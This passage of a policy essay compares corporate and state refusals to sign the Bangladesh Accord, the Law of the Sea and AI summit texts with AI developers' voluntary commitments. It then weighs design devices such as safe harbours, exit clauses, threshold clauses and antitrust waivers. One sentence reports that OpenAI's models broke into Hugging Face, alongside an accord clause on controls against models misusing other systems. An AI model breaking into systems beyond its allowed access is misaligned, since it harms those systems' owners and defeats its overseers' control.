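Gap described itself as "six sentences away" from signing the Bangladesh Accord. It offered to sign "today" in return for one change to how disputes were resolved, according to Reuters' *Gap looks for changes to how disputes resolved in courts*. Its chief executive, Glenn Murphy, told shareholders they should care about "unlimited legal liability and risk", as quoted in FDRA's *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers' Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord*.

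Lawyers disagreed about the legal risk to American companies. Johan Lubbe, an adviser to the National Retail Federation, thought claimants might try to hold them responsible for accidents anywhere in their supply chains. John Coffee of Columbia University agreed that American companies faced more litigation than European ones, partly because of class actions. But he pointed out that a recent Supreme Court ruling, *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum*, had made it much harder to sue in the United States over harm abroad. The arbitration clause was also loosely drafted. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2013) observed that it named no governing law, legal seat for the arbitration or procedural rules.

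Gap's lawyers therefore had some reason to worry, but Gap wanted much more than a limit on damages. It proposed that in most cases a company that ignored an arbitration order should face only expulsion. In the Los Angeles Times' *Wal-Mart, Gap skirt the issue* (2013), law professors argued that this would in effect release the company from its obligations. They were right, since a company that lost a case could leave instead of paying for repairs. A cap on damages would have answered Murphy's complaint about unlimited liability without making the agreement optional.

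The drafters had already conceded other points, letting companies choose how to help pay for repairs and dropping a duty to move orders from a failing factory to another one in Bangladesh. But they kept binding arbitration because years of voluntary programmes had failed to make the factories safe.

In July 2013 Gap, Walmart and 15 other North American companies launched their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. By then more than 70 companies had signed the Accord, according to rabble.ca's *Walmart/Gap program undermines progress in Bangladesh*. The Alliance also carried some legal liability. Members could sue one another for withholding promised money or continuing to use unsafe factories, according to a person familiar with the plan cited in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *U.S. Retailers Near Pact on Bangladesh Factory Safety*. Clean Clothes Campaign objected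 that workers could not enforce the programme and could only report breaches to the companies.

So Gap and Walmart seem to have accepted legal obligations to fellow companies but not to unions. Walmart nearly said this when it rejected the Accord, arguing that governance and dispute resolution were "appropriately left to retailers, suppliers and government". Cost may have mattered too. Some experts estimated that repairs would average $500,000 or more per factory, and the Accord did not specify how brands and factory owners would divide the cost.

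### Whether the lawsuits came

In July and October 2016, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands through the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They claimed that the brands had neither made suppliers fix hazards on time nor given them terms that made the repairs affordable. Levine and Ambast describe these as the first publicly known cases under the Accord.

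The loose drafting also caused trouble for the claimants. The two sides couldn't agree on a presiding arbitrator, and the clause did not say who should choose one. They eventually asked the court's secretary-general to resolve the matter. The arbitrators decided they had the power to hear the cases, but both brands settled before a final ruling.

One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). Of that, $2 million went to repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to a union fund for workers in supply chains. The settlement kept the brand's name secret, which limited the damage to its reputation.

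More than 200 brands had signed by then. If the other settlement cost about the same, the two together came to $4.6 million, or about $23,000 per signatory. That is less than a twentieth of the estimated cost of repairing one factory. This estimate leaves out legal fees and any claims that companies settled quietly, and a rare, enormous award of the kind Murphy feared was still possible. But for most signatories, repairs were probably a much larger burden than litigation.

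No American court is known to have used a brand's signature on the Accord against it, but some retailers that hadn't signed were sued. In 2015 an injured worker and a man whose wife had died at Rana Plaza sued Walmart, J.C. Penney and the Children's Place in Delaware. Walmart and J.C. Penney had joined the Alliance instead of the Accord. The Associated Press reported that the judge dismissed the suit because it came too late under Bangladeshi law and because the retailers owed no duty of care to another company's workers.

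A Canadian suit came closer to what the American retailers had feared, because the claimants argued that the retailer Loblaws had taken on responsibility for the workers by adopting social responsibility standards. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Loblaws & Bureau Veritas class action lawsuit (re Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh)* records that a court dismissed the case in 2017 and that an appeal failed in 2018. Both suits show that a company can be sued over factory safety without having signed anything binding. Because they concerned a disaster that happened before the Accord existed, they don't show how a court would treat a signature on it.

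Some signatories did not comply even though they were legally bound, and the binding clause mattered because the unions were willing to use it. When the unions filed their October 2016 case, none of that brand's known suppliers had finished the required repairs. A year later, one factory had gone from completing about half of its repairs to more than 90%, while many others were still near half.

Research on the two schemes has shown more about who ran them than about which worked better. Donaghey and Reinecke (2017), in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*, treat the Accord as industrial democracy, in which workers' representatives help to govern, and the Alliance as corporate social responsibility, in which companies lead. A survey reported by LSE found that 96% of workers in factories covered by either scheme felt safe, and that 90% said they could refuse to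 enter a building that seemed unsafe. But the survey combined the two groups of factories, so it can't show whether the binding scheme made them safer than the company-run one did.

### The United States and the Law of the Sea

Governments also refuse to sign texts they helped write. The best-known example is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States took a leading part in negotiating it from 1973 to 1982. President Reagan then refused to sign, mainly because of its rules on mining the deep seabed, which would have required mining companies to transfer technology. In 1983 he announced that the United States would still follow most of the convention's other rules, including those on navigation.

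Other countries eventually gave way on mining in a 1994 agreement that removed the compulsory transfers of technology and gave the United States more say over mining decisions. The Clinton administration signed it and sent the convention to the Senate, where approval requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate has never held a final vote, and the United States still hasn't joined. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block the convention. Many of them objected to giving an international body power over the United States.

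Changing the disputed clause persuaded the United States to sign but not to join, because the senators had objections of their own. The country could also stay out without giving up much, since it treats the navigation rules as customary law that applies to everyone. An AI developer can similarly benefit when its rivals follow a code that it has declined to sign.

### The safety report and two summit declarations

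The International AI Safety Report summarises research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and imposes no obligations. Thirty governments and international organisations, including China, the United Kingdom and the European Union, backed the second edition in February 2026, but the United States declined, according to TIME's *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the work, said that American officials had given feedback on earlier versions.

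The administration gave no public reason. Neither fear of litigation nor the burden of complying can explain its decision. It may have disagreed with the findings, worried that others would cite them in support of regulation, or wanted to show that it was keeping its distance from international bodies. But it didn't avoid such bodies entirely. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a later meeting at which a White House adviser spoke and a United Nations scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio, presented its first report.

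The United States also refused to back the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 but endorsed that of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Neither declaration was legally binding. The table compares the two summits' official texts.

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | 58 countries and two international bodies | 87 countries and two international bodies |
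| United States and United Kingdom | Neither signed | Both endorsed |
| Safety | Praises earlier summits for their work on AI safety | Never uses the word; refers to "potential security aspects" |
| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | Not mentioned |
| International governance | Reaffirms plans for a United Nations dialogue and scientific panel | Mentions neither, and stresses "respecting national sovereignty" |
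| Uses of the word "voluntary" | One | Ten |

The changes closely match American objections. In Paris, American officials argued that too much regulation would hold back growth, as *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (quoted by Dawn). The United States could endorse the Indian text without contradicting him because the text only "takes note" of most of the projects it lists. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, thought the American endorsement showed that the declaration suited AI companies and did little for the public.

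But the wording may not have been the only reason. The Trump administration had been in office for three weeks when the Paris summit began, and Transformer's *Leaked* had reported beforehand that American officials looked unlikely to sign. In New Delhi the United States also signed a separate declaration with India that promised a business-friendly approach, so it had a diplomatic reason to support its host. It isn't clear how much the United States influenced the summit text. The "revised" draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is dated nine days before the final version and is almost identical to it.

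Britain's choices are harder to explain by the wording. Its government had complained that the Paris declaration was too vague about global governance and did not address hard questions of national security. Yet it endorsed the New Delhi text, which is vaguer on both. Perhaps Britain didn't want to sign in Paris without the United States, and this concern no longer applied once Washington changed its position.

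### What carries over to AI developers

Gap and Walmart are the closest parallel to Meta, which refused a code supervised by a regulator but signed an accord under which auditors report to its own board. The companies in both industries complained of legal risk or uncertainty, but their choices suggest they cared at least as much about who would judge them.

The low cost of litigation under the Accord is less reassuring for AI developers. An inspector can see whether a factory has fire doors, but experts can disagree about whether a developer's tests of a model are "state-of-the-art". A developer could also face claims from far more people than a clothing brand could. So even if Gap exaggerated its legal risk, a developer might reasonably worry more about signing than Gap should have.

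Governments are a weaker comparison here, because nobody can sue a country for ignoring a summit declaration. The Law of the Sea is more useful as a warning to drafters that a concession to a developer's policy staff may not satisfy whoever has to sign.

Companies also became much more willing to sign after the Rana Plaza collapse. Two had joined the earlier agreement in the 13 months before the collapse, and more than 40 signed a similar text within a month after it, though Gap and Walmart still refused. The drafters had made some concessions, but these were small compared with the public pressure that followed more than 1,100 deaths. A serious AI accident might likewise lead some developers to sign a code they had refused.

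## Commitment designs that would make signing rational

Drafters who want a reluctant developer to sign can keep the promised conduct the same but reduce the lawsuits, later demands or lost ground to rivals that come with signing, or they can ask the developer to promise less. Many real clauses do some of each, so it matters what the public gives up in return with each one.

### Protection from lawsuits and fines

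Ohio passed a safe harbour law for cybersecurity in 2018. When customers sue a business for carelessness after hackers steal their data, the business has a defence if its written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised standard. A legislature could offer AI developers a similar defence, available only if they signed the EU code's safety chapter and followed it. A developer that feared private lawsuits would then have a reason both to sign and to comply.

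The EU offers signatories much less than this. *Article 101* of the AI Act, which covers fines, requires officials to take account of commitments a company has made in a code of practice. Under the European Commission's more cautious guidelines, officials "may" count such commitments in the company's favour, as the news site PYMNTS reported in July 2025. The Commission also promised that if a signatory had not carried out every measure immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it to catch up.

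A possible discount on fines is probably a weak reason to sign. A developer with a turnover of €100 billion faces a maximum fine of €3 billion. A 20% discount for signatories would save it €600 million if it received that fine, so at a 2% chance of the fine, the discount is worth €12 million. Fewer requests for information may well be worth more to a company of that size. The EU's terms also don't protect signatories from private claimants, who can sue over training data or an accident whatever the Commission thinks of the developer.

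A true safe harbour would protect developers who follow the code against private claims. Someone harmed by a model could then lose their case because the developer had followed the code, even if the code turned out to be inadequate. Developers would also have less reason to adopt a better precaution before the code was next revised.

A narrower protection would only stop claimants from using the signature as evidence. US courts already exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when a claimant offers it to prove negligence, partly so that companies don't delay repairs for fear that the repairs will be used against them. A legislature could treat signatures the same way. Claimants could still use the developer's tests, emails and published policies to prove negligence. This seems the better trade-off, but it needs a statute, because the drafters of a voluntary code can't decide what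 evidence a court admits.

### Promising steps instead of results

Drafters can lower the risk of lawsuits without any change in the law by asking for steps the company controls. In the 2023 White House text, companies committed to "developing a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" rather than promising that their models would be safe. A developer can ensure that it runs a test, but it can't guarantee that nobody will ever get around its safeguards.

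The 2026 White House accord mostly follows the same approach, with one exception. According to the wording in Free Press Journal, companies will have an outside auditor assess whether their controls operate as intended, which is a promise to take an action. But the controls must also "ensure" that no model breaks into other systems or uses them in ways the company did not intend, which a claimant could read as a promise of a result. OpenAI signed the accord two months after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A promise to test for this behaviour before release, and to hold back any model that shows it, would have been easier to keep and to check.

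A company can keep a promise to take certain steps and still release a dangerous model. It can also run only a token test. Drafters can limit this by tying a result to a decision, so that a model that fails a named test stays unreleased until it passes. This brings back some of the legal risk that a promise about steps avoids, because a court can tell whether the company released the model anyway.

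### Expiry, revision and exit

The 2023 text contains an expiry clause, which says the companies intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This reassures a developer that it won't have to satisfy both a voluntary text and a similar law, but it does little to reassure a developer that fears the law itself.

The clause is also vague about which regulation counts. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act each cover some of the same issues for some of the same companies, but neither is a US federal law. A signatory could argue that its promise had already lapsed, or that it would last for years. It also has an incentive to support a weak law that covers "substantially the same issues", because that law would end the stronger voluntary promise.

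A fixed end date would better address the fear of setting a precedent. If a commitment lapsed after two years unless the developer renewed it, the developer could try it without seeming to accept it for good. But the developer could also quietly let it lapse just as its models became more dangerous.

Drafters could also include a clause barring anyone from treating a signature as a precedent. The EU code comes close to this. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the code is meant to help companies meet their existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This gives a non-signatory such as Meta an argument if officials treat the code's measures as the legal minimum. But that wording didn't stop the AI Office from asking developers about outside evaluators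 in August 2026, and no clause in a European code can prevent California from copying its contents. A no-precedent clause would do the public little harm because it would have little effect. If it worked, regulators would lose a useful way to learn which measures are practical.

Revision is a more realistic worry for a developer, since the signatories of the White House accord ended up agreeing to deadlines two months after signing. The EU code handles this well. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign the updated version, so a stricter text does not bind them automatically. But companies may end up on different versions, and those that most need the new measures may stay on the old text.

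EU signatories may also withdraw at any time, which lowers the expected cost of signing. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that compliance will cost 50 units more than expected. That risk adds 10 units to the expected cost of signing if the developer can't leave, and only 3 if it can leave with embarrassment as bad for it as losing 15 units. But when a developer withdraws, the public loses the commitment in the cases where it would have changed the developer's conduct most.

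A commitment that developers can leave would lose less of its force if they had to give notice first. A country that leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events led to its decision. An AI commitment could require six months' notice and keep applying to any model already in training. A developer that changed its mind about the commitment could still leave, but leaving wouldn't exempt a model that had just failed a test.

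### Commitments that wait for rivals

If a developer would accept restraint as long as its competitors did too, drafters can write a commitment that binds only after a named set of companies has signed. None of the earlier devices helps such a developer.

Suppose there are three developers, and any one that holds back loses 10 and gives each of the others 6. If a signature binds immediately, each developer loses 10 by signing, whatever the others do, so nobody signs. But if all three held back, each would gain 12 from the others' restraint and lose 10 from its own, a net gain of 2. A commitment that takes effect only when all three have signed solves the problem. A developer can then sign without losing anything while it waits for the others, and all three are better off once everyone has signed.

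In this example, the agreement works only if all three companies are required to sign. If two signatures were enough, the two signatories would each gain 6 and give up 10, while the third company would gain 12 and give up nothing. But requiring unanimity gives each company a veto, which it can use to demand softer terms or block the agreement. The clothing companies' 2012 factory-safety agreement needed just four buyers to sign, but only two did.

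Choosing which companies to name is therefore the hard part. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has signed the EU code, so a condition that included them might never be met. Leaving them out would not reassure a developer that sees them as its main rivals. A list of names also goes out of date. The Paris climate agreement instead set a threshold, and took effect once at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. An AI commitment could similarly take effect once the developers of most models trained with more than a certain amount of computation had signed.

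Anthropic's policy has long contained a looser condition than a threshold clause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the February 2026 revision, points out that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. A threshold clause takes effect only once enough developers have signed, which anyone can check by counting the signatures. Anthropic's promise instead applied from the start and held until Anthropic decided that its rivals had not followed, so the company itself judged whether the condition had been met.

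Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay of 12 September, sorted his proposals by how many others would have to take part:

- each company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to at once and without conditions;
- developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

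Constantin reports that under Anthropic's version of the first step, the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. This arrangement makes later conditional promises more useful, because a developer that promises restraint only if its rivals hold back needs a way to know whether they are doing so, and it can't learn that from a count of signatures. The order of the steps is therefore sensible, although a developer that objects to outside supervision, as Meta seems to, would object most to the first step.

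### The antitrust waiver

The best protection against free-riding is a promise to slow down if named competitors do the same, but such a promise is an agreement between competitors and so creates antitrust risk. According to an article in Lawfare, this risk is serious because courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without weighing their benefits, and a coordinated pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

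Amodei acknowledged in the essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He requested a narrow waiver that would only require governments to permit safety talks between rivals, not take part in them. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver or legislation, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The next day, OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

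Altman and Amodei may both have been right, since existing law probably lets developers compare test methods and warn one another about flaws, but not agree on how fast to build. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an analysis by Miller, a lawyer, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, though the protection they offer varies.

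The waiver has little support in Washington. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" refers to established companies trying to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The plaintiffs in the September suit also use the request against the companies, so even asking for permission has become a little risky.

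Most of the antitrust specialists surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption for agreements between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. They still wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies should not balance lost competition against safety at all, because the Supreme Court's engineers ruling arguably forbids it and agencies would soon be weighing other political goals too. That respondent also preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A minority thought any explicit coordination needs an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope.

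The guidance most of them had in mind is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan a company has described to it. The letter makes a government case unlikely, but private plaintiffs, who are bringing the current lawsuits, can still sue.

There is little general guidance at the moment. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, says the Biden administration withdrew the long-standing guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of its term. In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what should replace them. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, wants the new version to protect collaborations whose members have a combined market share of up to 20%, or 25% for research and development. That would help small developers,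 but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together almost certainly exceed both limits, so it would not protect collaboration among the companies whose cooperation matters most for safety.

Another option is to reduce the damages. Under a US law on joint research, companies that notify the government of a qualifying venture and later lose a private antitrust suit owe only the actual losses, not three times that amount. Congress later extended similar protection to organisations that develop technical standards. A joint programme to test models might qualify, but an agreement to slow product releases probably would not.

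Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing, shared information and pooled resources even when these are clearly beneficial. Antitrust guidance could remove much of that fear without letting companies restrict output. A waiver that also covered limits on the pace of development would weaken antitrust protection more, because subscribers would lose the right to challenge an agreement that slowed improvements to their product, and rivals could use safety talks to make other agreements.

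An American antitrust waiver would not protect developers in Europe either. Constantin reports that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Developers that want a binding limit on pace might do better to ask governments to impose one, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other.

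### Room for disagreement

Offering a safe harbour won't persuade a developer that objects to what a clause requires, but drafters can still get that developer to sign the rest of the text.

The EU code lets companies sign individual chapters, as xAI did. This works because a company that skips a chapter still has legal duties on that subject. Under a purely voluntary text, companies could avoid any duty on a subject by skipping its chapter, and drafters would probably collect many signatures on the easy chapters.

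If developers can only accept or decline whole chapters, one that objects to a single measure must decline the entire chapter containing it. Treaty law allows a narrower exception, the reservation, by which a country joins a treaty but formally refuses particular provisions. A country may do this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The Law of the Sea convention forbids nearly all reservations, so the United States could not have joined it in 1982 and left out the seabed mining rules.

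If Meta's main objection was to outside evaluators, a reservation would have let it sign the rest of the safety chapter in 2025. Meta would also have had to name the measure it objected to, which Joel Kaplan did not do in his statement. Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047 listed remaining concerns and was effectively a reservation. However, every company may reserve against the same burdensome clause. Drafters can prevent this by marking a few measures as essential, though a company that objects to one of those will then refuse the whole text again.

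Under another design, "comply or explain", every company would either follow each measure or publish its reasons for doing something else. British listed companies have reported against their corporate governance code this way since the 1990s, and investors judge the explanations. Similarly, the EU suggests that developers that haven't signed its AI code compare their own measures with the code's, but they send this comparison to the AI Office and need not publish it. If they published it, outsiders could see whether a developer that refused to sign had a different method or none. The risk is that companies give bland explanations and nobody challenges them. The Seoul signatories could also depart from their approach if they explained why, and Mistral faced no known consequence for publishing no framework.

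Developers of open-weight models need more than a right to explain, because they can't perform some duties. Ee and O'Brien noted that the 2023 commitments did not address the subject. The chairs of the EU code went further in their November 2024 drafting principles. As summarised by IEU Monitoring (2024), these called for measures proportionate to risk and developer size, and for the code to reflect the Act's exemptions for open-source models. Those exemptions are of limited use to a developer whose models carry systemic risk.

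A duty designed for open models would require precautions before release instead of control afterward. A developer that publishes weights could test what happens after someone retrains the model to remove its safeguards, give it first to a small group of trusted users, and publish the weights only if the results are good. It should also keep a larger safety margin, since it can't recall the model. Such a duty might cost Meta more than the clause it replaced, and Meta might refuse that too. If drafters instead exempt open models from the duties that don't fit, they get the signature, but the commitment no longer provides the protection those duties were meant to give.

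### Two ways to turn minus 5 into plus 5

The illustrative developer used throughout declined its text because the costs exceeded the gains by 5. Halving the added probability of losing a lawsuit, from 2% to 1%, cuts the expected cost of litigation from 20 to 10, and the developer signs. A statute that kept the signature out of evidence might do this. Drafters could reach exactly the same result by removing most of what the text requires:

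| Term (illustrative) | Original text | Same text, half the litigation risk | Emptied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, regulatory benefit | 30 | 30 | 8 |
| s, reputation | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| c, compliance | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| L, litigation | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| P, precedent | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Gains minus costs | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Decision | Declines | Signs | Signs |

Signing the emptied text brings smaller benefits because a regulator has little reason to trust a company for promising so little, and customers learn little from it. The developer still signs because it has almost nothing to lose. A government could announce the two signatures in the same words, but they differ in c, the amount the developer spends on things it would not otherwise have done, which is 15 with legal protection and 2 with the emptied text.

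A government that badly wants signatures makes this worse. If it gives the emptied text the full regulatory benefit of 30, the developer gains 27 by signing, more than five times what it gains from the demanding version. Developers would then have a strong reason to use the drafting to weaken the text. The drafters of the EU code faced some of this pressure.

Compliance cost is an imperfect measure of substance. Some of the 15 may pay for duplicate reports that protect nobody, and cutting those would make signing easier without harming the public. A drafter who lowers c should therefore be able to name the measure they removed and explain why safety or other people's rights don't depend on it. The EU chairs could perhaps have done this for some of the copyright checks they dropped, but it would have been harder for illegal discrimination, which they moved from the risks developers must assess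 to those they may choose to assess.

### The case against designing for signatures

Some people would object to designing commitments that every developer will sign, partly because refusals are informative. If every developer signs, the public can't use signatures to tell the careful ones from the rest. When Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, people learned something about the company that they would not have learned if the chairs had softened the code until Meta signed.

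That is a good argument against removing a text's substance, but a weaker one against protecting signatories from lawsuits. When a developer refuses a text that carries real legal risk, outsiders can't tell whether it objects to the safety measures or to the legal risk. Without that risk, a refusal is more informative because it has one fewer innocent explanation. Exit rights and separate chapters help in the same way. If Meta had refused a code that let it opt out of individual measures, it would have been much harder to believe that it objected to only a few of them.

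The more basic objection is that governments should pass laws instead of collecting signatures. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this case against Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, replied that those supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them, and that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. He noted that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to delay selling its shares. One of the Chamber's respondents reached a similar conclusion from antitrust law, arguing that the major developers had already shown their incentives don't favour safety and that the best policy was to regulate in advance.

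Law has a decisive advantage over every device described here because it binds companies that refuse to sign. It removes free-riding among the developers it covers without a threshold clause or an antitrust waiver. Mistral signed but published nothing, while Meta refused to sign and published a framework anyway, which suggests that legal duties may influence developers more than signatures do.

But legislators face the same trade-off between substance and support. Senator Wiener removed most of the strong provisions of SB 1047 before California had a law, even though he was seeking votes and a governor's signature rather than Anthropic's. Legislating is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. A statute that fixed the details of model testing in 2024 would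 now describe models that nobody uses. The EU addressed this by putting the duties in the law and the details in a code, which the AI Office can revise every two years.

Amodei calls for legislation as well as voluntary commitments. His September essay asked governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, and a general pacing of progress at the frontier. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this voluntarily and hopes to formalise the steps over time. A voluntary trial can show legislators which measures work. Developers that want legislation will see that precedent as a benefit, but those that don't will have a reason not to take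 part, and an expiry clause is unlikely to change their minds.
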